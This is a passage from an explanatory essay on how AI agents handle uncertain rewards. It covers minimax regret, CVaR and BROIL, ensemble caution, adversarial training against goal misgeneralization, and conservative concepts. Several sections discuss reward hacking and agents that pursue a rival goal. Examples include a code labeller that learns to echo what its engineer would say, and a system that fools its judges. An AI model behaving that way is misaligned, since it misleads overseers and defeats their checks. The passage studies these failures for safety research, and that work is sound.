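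Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a driving simulator with three features, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and speed. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, causing 2.23 collisions per second. An earlier algorithm, which matches the expert's average features, copied this driving exactly. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed without hitting anything or leaving the road, and did the same when it had no expert to watch.

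The learner could improve on the expert because the researchers had specified which features were good. Every candidate rewarded safe driving and speed, and the candidates differed only in how much. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure whether a feature is good or bad to include both the feature and its negative. If the designers do this for every feature, the learner can no longer guarantee a higher reward than the expert's, and it mimics the expert. One of the candidates then rewards collisions, so the learner can be sure of doing no worse than a terrible driver only by driving the same way.

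### Options that the robot turns down

Minimax regret can also depend on options the robot doesn't take. Suppose the robot finds a public staircase that it is allowed to use but can't really drive on. The staircase scores 0 under R1 and 12 under R2. The best score under R2 is now 12 instead of 4, so the track's largest regret rises from 4 to 11. The road's largest regret stays at 10 and the staircase's is 14, so the robot switches from the track to the road.

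A defender of the rule can reply that the staircase is relevant because it shows how much the robot would give up if R2 were right. That seems fair when a person has drawn up a short list of options. But an agent that finds its own options by searching through thousands may choose differently depending on how long it searches.

The rule can also call for choosing at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to worst-case planning, gives an example with uncertain rewards in which the best policy randomizes with probability one half. With the original four options, a delivery robot that goes through the garden on one trip in 25 and takes the track on the others has an average regret of 3.84 under both candidates, slightly less than the 4 for always taking the track. Under minimax regret, the robot would therefore sometimes go through the garden, and designers who don't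 want that have to forbid random policies.

### CVaR as a dial

Unlike maximin and minimax regret, *CVaR* (conditional value at risk) uses the robot's probabilities. The robot sorts the cases from worst to best and averages the scores in a chosen worst fraction. R2 has probability 0.1 and never scores an action higher than R1 does, so the worst 10% of cases are the R2 cases. The worst 50% also include R1 cases with total probability 0.4, so the garden's score is (0.1 × (−20) + 0.4 × 14) / 0.5 = 7.2.

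| Action | Worst 10% | Worst 50% | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Private track | 1 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Garden | −20 | 7.2 | 10.6 |

The robot takes the road for any fraction up to 15%, the track from there up to 62.5%, and the garden beyond that.

In this table, the dial only changes how probable R2 is treated as being. Averaging over the worst half doubles R2's weight from 0.1 to 0.2, and averaging over the worst tenth raises it to 1. The effect of a setting therefore depends on the probabilities the robot starts with. If it had started with a probability of 0.01 for R2, averaging over the worst tenth would give the garden a score of 10.6, and the robot would drive through it. The 0.1 was a guess, so a designer who insists on the worst tenth is still relying on a guess.

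CVaR is at least better than an older measure, value at risk, which uses only the score at the edge of the worst fraction. If R2 had a probability of 0.09, the edge of the worst 10% would fall among the R1 cases. Value at risk would then give the garden a score of 14, as if R2 didn't exist, while CVaR would give it −16.6.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, applied CVaR to agents that infer rewards from demonstrations. They thought that planning for the worst case made agents too timid, like a car that never merges onto a busy highway, and that planning for the average made them too bold. Their method, BROIL, samples reward functions from a posterior and finds the policy that maximizes

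λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

This is the plain average at λ = 1 and counts only the worst cases at λ = 0. With the worst 10% as the tail, the delivery robot takes the road when λ is below 0.37, the garden when λ is above 0.93, and the track in between. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, so BROIL can handle thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

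In the first test, a factory machine aged through four states, and in each state the agent could replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing carried a small penalty on average but occasionally a very large one, more so as the machine got older. The agent had 2,000 sampled reward functions and no demonstrations, and the tail was the worst 1%. At λ = 1 the agent never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little average reward for much better results in the tail.

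The second test was a grid of white and red cells with one demonstration, which kept to white cells on the way to an exit. The demonstration didn't show how bad red cells were, or whether someone starting in the far corner should cut through them. At the most cautious setting, λ = 0, the agent cut through a red cell, because white cells might be bad too and the long way round was also a risk. When Brown and colleagues instead measured each policy's reward relative to the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red cells completely at the same setting, because any candidate reward that made red cells bad would make an agent that crossed one look worse than a demonstrator who never did.

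BROIL did better than a maximin method and a method that ignores risk. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on reward functions from the same posterior that BROIL had planned with, so the results show that the optimization works but not whether the posterior contained what the demonstrator wanted. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), lists other ways to get the posterior, including inverse reward design. A robot could therefore run Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inference and then plan with CVaR instead of the worst case.

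### Candidates from a set of neural networks

BROIL still needs a posterior as input. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained 2,000 neural networks, each from a different random starting point, to predict the reward in familiar situations, and treated each network as a candidate. The networks' predictions are mostly similar in familiar situations but can differ in new ones. To choose a policy, the algorithm repeatedly draws *N* networks, finds the *k* under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy for those. This approximates CVaR over the worst *k*/*N* of cases, so "1-of-20" is roughly the worst 5%.

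In the main test, the agent saw handwritten digits and had eleven actions. Ten named a digit and earned 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh always earned 0.25. The researchers interpreted it as asking for help, but they didn't tell the agent this. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help with less than 2% of the clothing. The 1-of-20 agent, planning for one picture at a time, asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. The letters it labeled as digits were ones that look like digits, such as *o* and *s*. It asked for help with only 2% of ordinary digits.

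The agent had worked out that asking for help was the safe action. Asking always gave the same reward, so all the networks agreed about it, while they disagreed about the rewards for other actions on a picture of a boot. When the agent instead had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures at once, it asked for help only 29% of the time. The algorithm was picking the networks that predicted the lowest average reward over thousands of pictures, and a network that predicts low rewards for one boot may predict high ones for the next. For a similar reason, taking the worst case over whole routes in Lavaland made the agent less cautious than taking it at each step.

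Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested agents in a small driving game where obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but later appeared on the road. Agents that planned for the average of the candidate rewards almost always drove at full speed. More cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the reward networks had extended the penalty for hitting obstacles in the ditches to those on the road.

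The approach failed when the agent had too little training data. With 1% of the digit pictures and slightly noisy rewards, making the rule more pessimistic did not make the agent ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help gave a constant reward. With 10% of the pictures, the agent was cautious again, even more so than with the full set. The agent therefore needs at least one option it knows well, and a real novel situation might not include one. The researchers also had no reward function for the novel situations, so they could only judge whether the behavior looked sensible.

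More recent work keeps the idea that disagreement or unfamiliarity should lower a score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an action's score where an ensemble of models or a group of simulated human raters disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses no ensemble and applies to language models that write several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. It trains a small network to predict another network's output on familiar text, and treats a large prediction error on a new answer as a sign that the reward model may be wrong about it. Its evidence consists of experiments and a proof for a simplified linear case.

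*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can amplify reward hacking in reasoning models once they start learning from new interactions. Conservative training here means keeping the model close to a reference policy, and reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in ways nobody intended. People usually assume that more conservatism at this stage makes later training safer. The result suggests that an agent trained cautiously still needs a cautious rule when it acts.

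### A common scale

Scores under different candidate rewards are comparable only if they use the same unit. Multiplying every R1 score by ten doesn't change which route scores highest under R1, but it raises the track's regret under R1 from 4 to 40, and minimax regret then selects the garden. Multiplying only the R2 scores by four makes it select the road. Expected value has the same problem, since doubling the R2 scores changes its choice from the garden to the track.

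| Rule | Choice in the original table | Needs probabilities | Depends on each candidate's zero | Depends on each candidate's unit | Depends on rejected options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Garden | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CVaR, worst 50% | Track | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | Road | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | Track | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Candidate rewards already share a unit if the agent built them from rewards it received directly. R1 and R2 both score the road 4 points above waiting, so that difference can serve as their common unit. Candidates inferred from behavior don't come with a shared unit, because a reward ten times as large would lead to the same behavior.

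Liu and colleagues fix the unit by requiring all candidates to have the same average and variance in the situations that their reference policy visits. They show that the particular values don't affect the best policy. The requirement itself does matter, because it puts a designer who cares little about ordinary trips and a great deal about gardens on the same scale as one with the opposite priorities.

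### Do diminishing returns do the work?

Armstrong has argued that the behavior these rules are meant to prevent is sometimes right. In his example, a robot moves among three squares in a row. Under one candidate reward it earns 1 for each turn on the left square, and under the other it earns 1 for each turn on the right square. If the left candidate has a probability of 50.1%, the robot gets the highest expected reward by going left and staying there forever.

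Although the robot completely ignores a candidate that is almost as likely, someone who wants it on the right should still agree to this rule if they have to choose before anyone knows which candidate will come out ahead. The rule gives them an even chance of getting every turn. If the robot walked back and forth instead, it would spend half its time crossing the middle, and each side would get only one turn in four.

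Going all in is a good policy only if the intended reward has a fair chance of being ranked first. That reward also can't be much harder to satisfy than the other candidates, or the robot will put its effort into the easier ones. And the rewards have to be linear, so that the thousandth turn on a square is worth as much as the first. Armstrong thinks people don't value most things this way. A world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than a world with both. He thinks we dislike the all-in robot partly because we know this about our preferences but left it out of the rewards.

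If the designers put diminishing returns back into the rewards, maximizing the average produces balance. Armstrong's version makes the next turn on a square worth 1/(log *n* + 1) after *n* turns there. The robot then keeps returning to both squares as long as neither has zero probability, but it could take a long time to start. With odds of nine to one, and ignoring the penalty for crossing, it would spend about 3,000 turns on the likelier square before first moving to the other.

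To test the argument, suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips a day and can take only the road or the garden. A trip through the garden gains 10 points over the road under R1 and loses 24 under R2. The average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 24 = 6.6, so a robot with linear rewards drives through the garden all 100 times. If the *n*th shortcut of the day instead gains only 10/*n* points under R1, because the company has little use for a robot that finishes hours early, the robot takes the garden three times and the road 97 times, with no special rule for caution.

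But harm can have diminishing returns too, since a lawn that the robot has already ruined can't get much worse. If the *n*th crossing also loses only 24/*n* under R2, the average gain is 6.6/*n*, which is always positive, so the robot again makes 100 trips through the garden. Assuming diminishing returns in general therefore isn't enough. The designers need to know what diminishes and how fast, and they can't learn either from the robot's training on roads. Even the robot that mostly kept to the road drove through the garden on its first trip.

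A curved reward can also produce the same choices as a cautious rule. The pessimistic formula from the previous section, −τ × log E[exp(−*R*/τ)], ranks actions exactly as an ordinary average would if each score *R* were first replaced by −exp(−*R*/τ), a curve on which every extra point is worth less than the one before. With the original table, the formula ranks the garden first when τ is above about 40, the road when it is below about 1.3, and the track in between. A designer who can choose the curve can therefore get any of these choices by maximizing expected value. Armstrong adds a reason for using a curve, which is that it should come from what people value.

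Balancing the candidate rewards doesn't by itself make a robot cautious, either. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that aims for variety by covering all the candidate rewards in proportion to their probabilities, whereas ordinary training settles on the most heavily weighted ones. With this method, the delivery robot would take the garden route on 90% of trips and the road on 10%. This covers both candidates, but the robot would average −17.6 per trip if R2 were right.

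If the designers knew the right curves, a special rule would mainly have to protect the robot from bad probabilities. Armstrong considers good probabilities the hardest condition to secure. If the robot favors R1 only because it prefers simple rules, curvature can't correct that bias. The bias doesn't affect minimax regret if R2 is among the candidate rewards.

Armstrong would rather correct the probabilities. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he considers an agent that knows its proxy reward differs from the true one, but not in which direction. The possible errors cancel on average, so the agent maximizes the proxy as if it were correct. He then supposes the agent also knows that maximizing the proxy scores lower on the true reward than some default policy. People usually mean this when they cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once someone optimizes for it. The errors no longer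 cancel, and the agent stops simply maximizing the proxy.

Suppose the delivery robot's proxy scores are those of R1, and the error for each route is +20 or −20 with equal odds. The garden, the proxy's highest-scoring route, averages 14. Once the robot learns that this route is worse than waiting, only the −20 error is possible, and the garden drops to −6. The robot then takes the track, where the errors still cancel. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that an agent that knows only that one policy is bad will find another that also scores very well on the proxy, and will have no evidence against it. Armstrong conceded that a single fact helps only to a limited extent.

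*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) likewise builds caution into the agent's beliefs, but uses a single very broad prior instead of a worst case over several. In reviewing earlier work, the paper acknowledges that an agent in fully general environments can't guarantee safety without some outside guidance.

There is still a reasonable case for using minimax regret with the delivery robot. Its makers have no evidence for the nine-to-one odds and don't know how harm to the garden adds up, but they have two candidate rewards in a common unit and a short list of routes. If they had good evidence for the odds and the rewards, they could use the average instead without losing anything.

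## Can worst-case training settle the goal before deployment?

Maximin, minimax regret and CVaR are rules for a robot that already has several candidate rewards. The makers of the delivery robot could have narrowed the candidates earlier by training it somewhere they call for different behavior. A few runs beside a garden, with a correct score for driving through it, would have ruled out R1, which counts any surface the robot can drive on as a path.

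But someone has to think of the garden first, just as someone had to think of moving the coin in CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, uses a second program, the *adversary*, to find such cases. The adversary chooses the training levels where the agent's regret is largest, that is, where the agent scores furthest below the best possible score. An agent that has learned the wrong goal still does well wherever that goal agrees with the intended one, so its regret is large mainly where the two conflict. The adversary keeps choosing those levels until the agent pursues the intended goal there too.

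This way nobody has to list the candidate reward functions, as inverse reward design requires. Unlike Regan and Boutilier's imagined opponent, the adversary chooses the world but not the reward function.

### The two theorems

Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it ends with a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible on its training objective. Ordinary training optimizes the average value over a fixed mixture of levels, and a share α of them are distinguishing. Values range from 0 to 1. In each distinguishing level, some policy is optimal for the rival goal but falls more than C short of the best value under the intended reward. In deployment, the share of distinguishing levels rises to β.

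Let *V*(π) be the average value of a policy π under the intended reward, and *V*\* the best average value that any policy could get on the same levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is perfect for the rival goal in deployment and has

*V*(π) ≥ *V*\* − ε in training, but *V*(π) < *V*\* − β × C in deployment.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the rival goal on every level. This policy loses nothing on levels where the goals agree and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the allowed error ε. For example, if ε is 0.01 and one level in 200 is distinguishing, an agent that ignores the coin can still count as well trained. The theorem shows only that training may end with such a policy, since it makes no assumption about which goal an agent is more inclined to learn. It also suggests that no fixed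 percentage of distinguishing levels is enough for every agent, because the percentage needed depends on ε.

The second theorem is about minimax regret. Let *G*(π, θ) be the regret of π in level θ. If the largest *G*(π, θ) over all levels is within ε of the smallest maximum that any policy can achieve, then

*V*(π) ≥ *V*\* − ε in deployment,

whatever mixture of levels deployment brings. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play each one perfectly, so the smallest achievable maximum is zero. The regret of π is therefore at most ε in every level, and at most ε on average over any mixture. The converse holds too. A policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible mixture must be one of these approximate minimax-regret policies. If the adversary only gets within η of the largest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

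The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see which level it is in. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. A mouse with only one try does best by choosing at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in each. Minimax regret then doesn't require the mouse to get its regret below 0.5 in any other maze. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe how training then stalls because the adversary samples only levels where the regret can't fall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think a refinement like theirs could fix this.

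Small regret also does not rule out serious harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that measuring performance against the best possible result does not distinguish a disappointing outcome from a damaging one. Suppose a ruined garden scores 0, a perfect delivery scores 1, and having no robot scores 0.98. A robot that scores within 0.05 of the best could then be worse than no robot.

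### Three games with a mouse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated maze games, each on a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls. The reward was always correct.

| Game | Intended goal | Rival goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere |
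| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the third game, the mouse needs a key for each chest. When keys are scarce, collecting them eagerly is nearly right, but when there are ten keys for three chests, it wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001, or one in 100,000, to 0.1. For ordinary training they used *domain randomization*, which draws each new batch of levels from the fixed mixture. They compared it with two methods that use an adversary:

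- *Robust prioritized level replay* (PLR) draws levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a stock of 4,096. The agent trains only on levels from the stock.
- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small changes to the levels it has just used, and adds the altered copies to the stock if their regret is high. In the main experiments these changes could move walls or the mouse's starting point, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

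Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner game and the keys game until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this. At lower shares, the mice still did well on the usual levels, but on the distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys.

The adversaries usually picked distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the mixture. In the corner game, every version with an adversary learned the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mixture, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest version, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, learned the intended goal in all three games at every positive share tested. It needed to find only a few distinguishing levels because it could then generate variations on them. The weaker versions each failed below some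 threshold share. The second theorem predicts no such threshold for true minimax-regret policies, so these versions cannot have been finding them. Tests with the cheese in different places also found positions where a mouse that otherwise did well still failed.

Training with an adversary took about twice as much computing time as ordinary training in the two cheese games, because the adversary had to try out levels that the agent never trained on. Spending the extra time on more ordinary training did not have the same effect. In the dish game, at a share of one in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

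The distinguishing levels don't have to look much like those in deployment. In another test of the corner game, the cheese in the distinguishing levels could appear only in a small region around the corner. The adversarial methods still found these levels and in some cases taught the mouse to go for cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region.

### Estimating regret

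In the keys game, training with the ACCEL adversary did worse than ordinary training when ACCEL had to estimate regret from the agent's own scores.

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible score in each level, which the researchers found by writing a solver for each game. For the keys game, the solver went through 21,600 possible orders in which the mouse could collect the keys and open the chests. The other version of the adversary estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average score on a level from the agent's highest score ever on that level.

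This estimate fails when the agent has never done well on a level. A mouse that collects far too many keys rarely scores highly by luck when there are only three chests. Its best score so far is close to its usual score, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary passes over the levels where the mouse makes this mistake. ACCEL's greater flexibility seems to have made this problem worse.

Most real tasks have no solver. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments because calculating it requires the optimal policy. It uses *learnability* instead, a score that favors levels the agent solves some of the time. This may be a poor substitute for finding wrong goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner would almost never reach cheese in the opposite corner, so that level could be scored as too hard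 and left out. Nobody had studied learnability in this context when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. Their own estimate did better, but they aimed to improve how well agents generalize, which is a different question from which goal agents learn.

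### Why the worst score is not enough

An adversary could choose the levels where the agent scores lowest, and so avoid estimating the best possible score. The agent would then be trained to maximize its worst-case score, an objective called maximin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this can leave the wrong goal in place. A simplified version of the corner game, where the agent scores 1 for getting the cheese and 0 otherwise, shows why.

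| Level | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner | Stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese sealed off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Worst score** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No mouse can get the sealed-off cheese, so every policy has a worst score of 0 and all policies are equally good under maximin. Every policy has zero regret in that level, because the best possible score there is also 0. A maximin policy only has to do as well as possible in the hardest levels. If the best possible score in the hardest level is 0.2, a policy that scores 0.2 everywhere counts as optimal, even if it could score 1 in most levels by going for the cheese.

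The experiments matched this expectation. For most of the training mixtures in the corner game, about 80% of the levels stocked by adversaries that looked for low scores were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the levels from the usual generator. Agents trained with these adversaries did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because most of their training offered no reward to learn from. Adversaries that looked for high regret quickly dropped unsolvable levels from their stocks.

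### A correct reward in unfamiliar places

The theorems and experiments assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. An adversary finds the levels with the highest regret under the designers' reward, so if that reward is wrong there, the agent trains intensively on the wrong behavior.

Suppose the delivery company's simulator includes gardens, but its reward designer thought only of roads and chose R1. Under R1, a robot that keeps to the road has a regret of 10 wherever there is a garden. The adversary therefore keeps picking gardens until the robot learns to drive through all of them. Ordinary training would have shown the robot few gardens and might not have taught it to leave the road.

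Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. They suggest that future methods could treat the goal as unsettled in rare distinguishing levels and encourage safe behavior there, which would amount to training a conservative agent.

Learning the reward from human judgments doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a low enough average error in a reward model guarantees low worst-case regret. But for any fixed average error, some realistic training datasets still allow high regret, mainly because optimizing the learned reward leads the agent into situations that the data barely covered. An adversary that searches for unusual levels would presumably lead it there faster.

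### When no training situation separates the goals

The simulator might also contain no gardens. ACCEL could learn the intended goal even when the original mixture had no distinguishing levels, but only if the researchers had included edits that could create them, for instance by moving the cheese to a random place.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the case where nothing available in training distinguishes two goals. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training can draw on. The rival goal diverges substantially from the intended one if, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for the rival does very badly by the intended goal. They prove that if both conditions hold, and training may return any agent that is optimal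 throughout training, then it may return one that competently pursues the rival goal in new situations.

The proof takes an agent that is optimal for the rival goal everywhere. Because the two goals have the same optimal policies in training, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal there, so no training score or test can count against it. An adversary doesn't help, because the agent's regret is zero in every situation the adversary could choose.

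The result depends on the training method not favoring any of the agents that are optimal in training. Real methods do favor some over others, even if nobody intended it. In the dish game, the researchers gave the mouse six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which biased it toward the dish. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. Designers could in principle bias an agent toward the intended goal similarly, but they would need to know which features of training have that effect. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem and compares agents from more than 100 training procedures in over 250 unfamiliar environments each. It notes that comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages affects what an agent does outside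 training.

For some rival goals, the situations that would separate them are missing from training because the engineer's reward would be wrong there. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer trains an agent to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label the engineer gives during training is right. The agent might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These goals differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. If the engineer leaves such code out, training may produce either agent. If the engineer includes it and labels it wrongly in a way the agent can learn to predict, then under some technical conditions, every agent that is optimal in training will give the engineer's answer instead of the true one.

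Better tools would let the engineer judge more of the code correctly, and training could then include that code. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask an AI system about. Abdel Sadek and colleagues see another reason for hope: more capable AI systems should also make better adversaries, which would find rare high-regret situations more reliably. That seems right for mazes, where it is clear whether the mouse got the cheese. A better adversary would find more of the code that the engineer misjudges, but it would not correct the labels. The agent would then first face the difference between "correct" and "what the engineer would call correct" in deployment, and would have to act before anyone had settled which was meant.

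## Can a concept be learned narrowly enough to be safe?

When training doesn't distinguish between two goals, a system's developers can still influence which one it defaults to. They could have it learn concepts so narrowly that things unlike the training examples don't count as instances. The delivery robot would then learn that a path is a surface much like the roads it has driven on. This would exclude both the track and the garden, without anyone having to list R1 and R2.

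On Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI safety, proposed learning concepts narrowly. His article *Conservative concept boundary* starts with a person who has a set of numbers in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit these answers.

| Rule | How many numbers from 1 to 30 it accepts |
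|---|---|
| Odd | 15 |
| Odd from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

Given four examples that are all primes from 3 to 19, a learner that looks for the simplest rule will choose "odd", which also accepts −1 and 9^999. A *conservative concept boundary* is a simple rule that fits the examples while accepting as few other things as possible. "Odd from 3 to 19" is one such rule, and "prime from 3 to 19" is another that is narrower but slightly more complicated. A list of the four examples is narrower still, but it isn't simple and accepts nothing new. Yudkowsky gives no formula for how much extra complexity to accept in exchange for a narrower rule.

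### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's main example is a powerful AI system that has to make a real burrito that people can eat safely. Its makers show it five burritos and five other things, and they want a sixth burrito that isn't an exact copy of any of the five.

The simplest rule that separates the examples might accept a burrito full of botulinum toxin, because none of the five negative examples contained any. If the makers added that burrito as a negative example, the system might still accept one containing ricin, and if they added that too, it might accept one containing radioactive iodine. A narrow rule relies on the positive examples instead. None of the five good burritos contains poison, so a rule that accepts little beyond them should exclude all three poisons, as well as any that the makers never thought of.

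The five example burritos may contain no black beans, just as they contain no poison. The examples don't show which new ingredients are harmless and which are deadly, so a rule narrow enough to exclude every unfamiliar poison will probably exclude some good fillings too. The makers can allow more fillings by adding examples of other good burritos, which is easier than listing every poison.

Two burritos can also look the same on camera when only one is poisoned. A boundary around images would include both, so Arbital recommends drawing it around the causes of those images in the system's world model. This works only if the model represents the poison. A model that leaves out toxins would fail in the same way as the Lavaland classifier, which had no label for lava.

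The preference for familiar things can also apply to the system's methods. A *conservative planner* prefers steps that resemble plans people have already approved, or the usual way of doing the job. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building nanomachines to assemble one. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI watches human players run around in a game and then designs an agent to move a box across a room. The agent could fly, but a conservative plan would keep it on the ground, as the players were.

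Such a planner might stop a disaster that another safeguard had missed. Suppose a loophole in a limit on side effects lets a system turn everything in reach into pink cars. The plan would still need a step like taking stars apart for material, which doesn't resemble anything people have approved.

The unusual plan may sometimes be the best one, perhaps because using the nanomachine has fewer side effects than using any kitchen. The system could then show the unusual step to a person before acting. This works only if the person can judge the step, which may be hard when it involves a nanomachine.

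Yudkowsky doesn't claim that narrow concepts and plans would be enough to make an AI safe. In an early AI safety proposal, an AI would learn what a good outcome is from examples of smiling faces. If it learned a simple concept of a smile, it might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces. A narrower concept might include only smiles on living people who are feeling pleasure, but a conservative planner might produce those by familiar means, such as giving people heroin. Yudkowsky considers this closer to what the designers wanted, but still not safe.

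### Assuming the worst or asking

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, made the idea part of a research agenda. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the agenda, which Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch co-wrote. In the agenda's example, a system sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then has to make screwdrivers. If it learns the simplest possible concept, it might make extremely tiny ones, which could be cheaper and easier to produce. If it learns the narrowest possible concept, it might report that it can't make any, since it can't copy one of the 10,000 exactly.

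Taylor and her co-authors wanted something in between, but they weren't sure what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether the term describes a single natural kind of thing. They also doubted the obvious ways to build one. For example, a system could train until a second program can't tell its screwdrivers from real ones. But it would fail if it lacked the exact shade of paint, even if its screwdrivers were good.

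A related topic on the agenda, *inductive ambiguity identification*, is about systems that detect when their examples leave a question open and then consult a person. MIRI compares the two ideas using a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and considers cooking the cat. A robot that detects ambiguity would stop and ask whether cats are food. A robot with conservative concepts would assume that they aren't, because it is safer to count too few things as food than too many.

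The usual illustration of ambiguity is the story of a network that was supposed to recognize tanks but learned to recognize the weather, because the photographs with tanks and those without were taken on different days. *Inductive ambiguity*, a companion article to Yudkowsky's, describes how a person given such pictures might ask which of the possible categories was meant, or make new pictures that distinguish them.

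The agenda also suggests combining the two ideas, by defining the conservative concept as everything that is unambiguously an instance.

### Is it only a cautious classifier?

A reader of the Arbital article asked whether a conservative concept boundary was just a classifier that avoids false positives and stays simple. Another wrote down a formula for training one, where λ sets how much simplicity matters:

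100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity)

The reply was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the hard part is that training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. The number example supports this. "Odd" correctly rejects 4, 14 and 28, so its false-positive penalty is zero at any weight, and the complexity term then favors it over the narrower rules. To get a narrow rule, the formula would have to count how many unlabeled things a rule accepts, and its designers would have to decide which unlabeled things to count.

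In a stronger objection, Paul Christiano (2016), another AI safety researcher, proposed that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make whatever is most likely to be one. In the number example, if the distribution covers the first three rules in the table, only the primes from 3 to 19 have probability 1, so maximizing the probability gives the narrow concept without any extra work.

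The result depends on which rules the distribution covers. The rule "prime", with no upper limit, also fits the seven answers. If the only candidates are "odd" and "prime", 1,000,000,007 is certain to be in the set because it is both. Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply. If the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones are fresh, the burrito judged most likely to qualify may be absurdly fresh, unless one of the candidate rules excludes burritos that are too fresh. The system might also learn how people judge burritos and then make a strange object that convinces them it is one. He granted that the two approaches might be equivalent if the candidate rules were chosen with enough imagination.

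Three days later, Christiano separated two cases. He felt hopeless about the first, in which the system has to extend the concept to new examples as people intended. In the second, a burrito is whatever some real judging process would accept, given enough time. If the system can learn which things are definitely burritos, it can earn high reward by making only those, so nobody needs to build a narrow concept into it.

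Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that couldn't be tricked and knew about every poison. Christiano answered that the judge might only need to be modestly more powerful than the producer. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times the producer's resources on each and increase the total resources used by only half. He thought this was probably possible, but called it the biggest open problem for his approach. His argument seems strong if such a judge exists, but that judge would also resolve the ambiguity. Narrow concepts matter most when there is no judge, or when it would check the burrito only after someone had eaten it.

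### Answering only when every rule agrees

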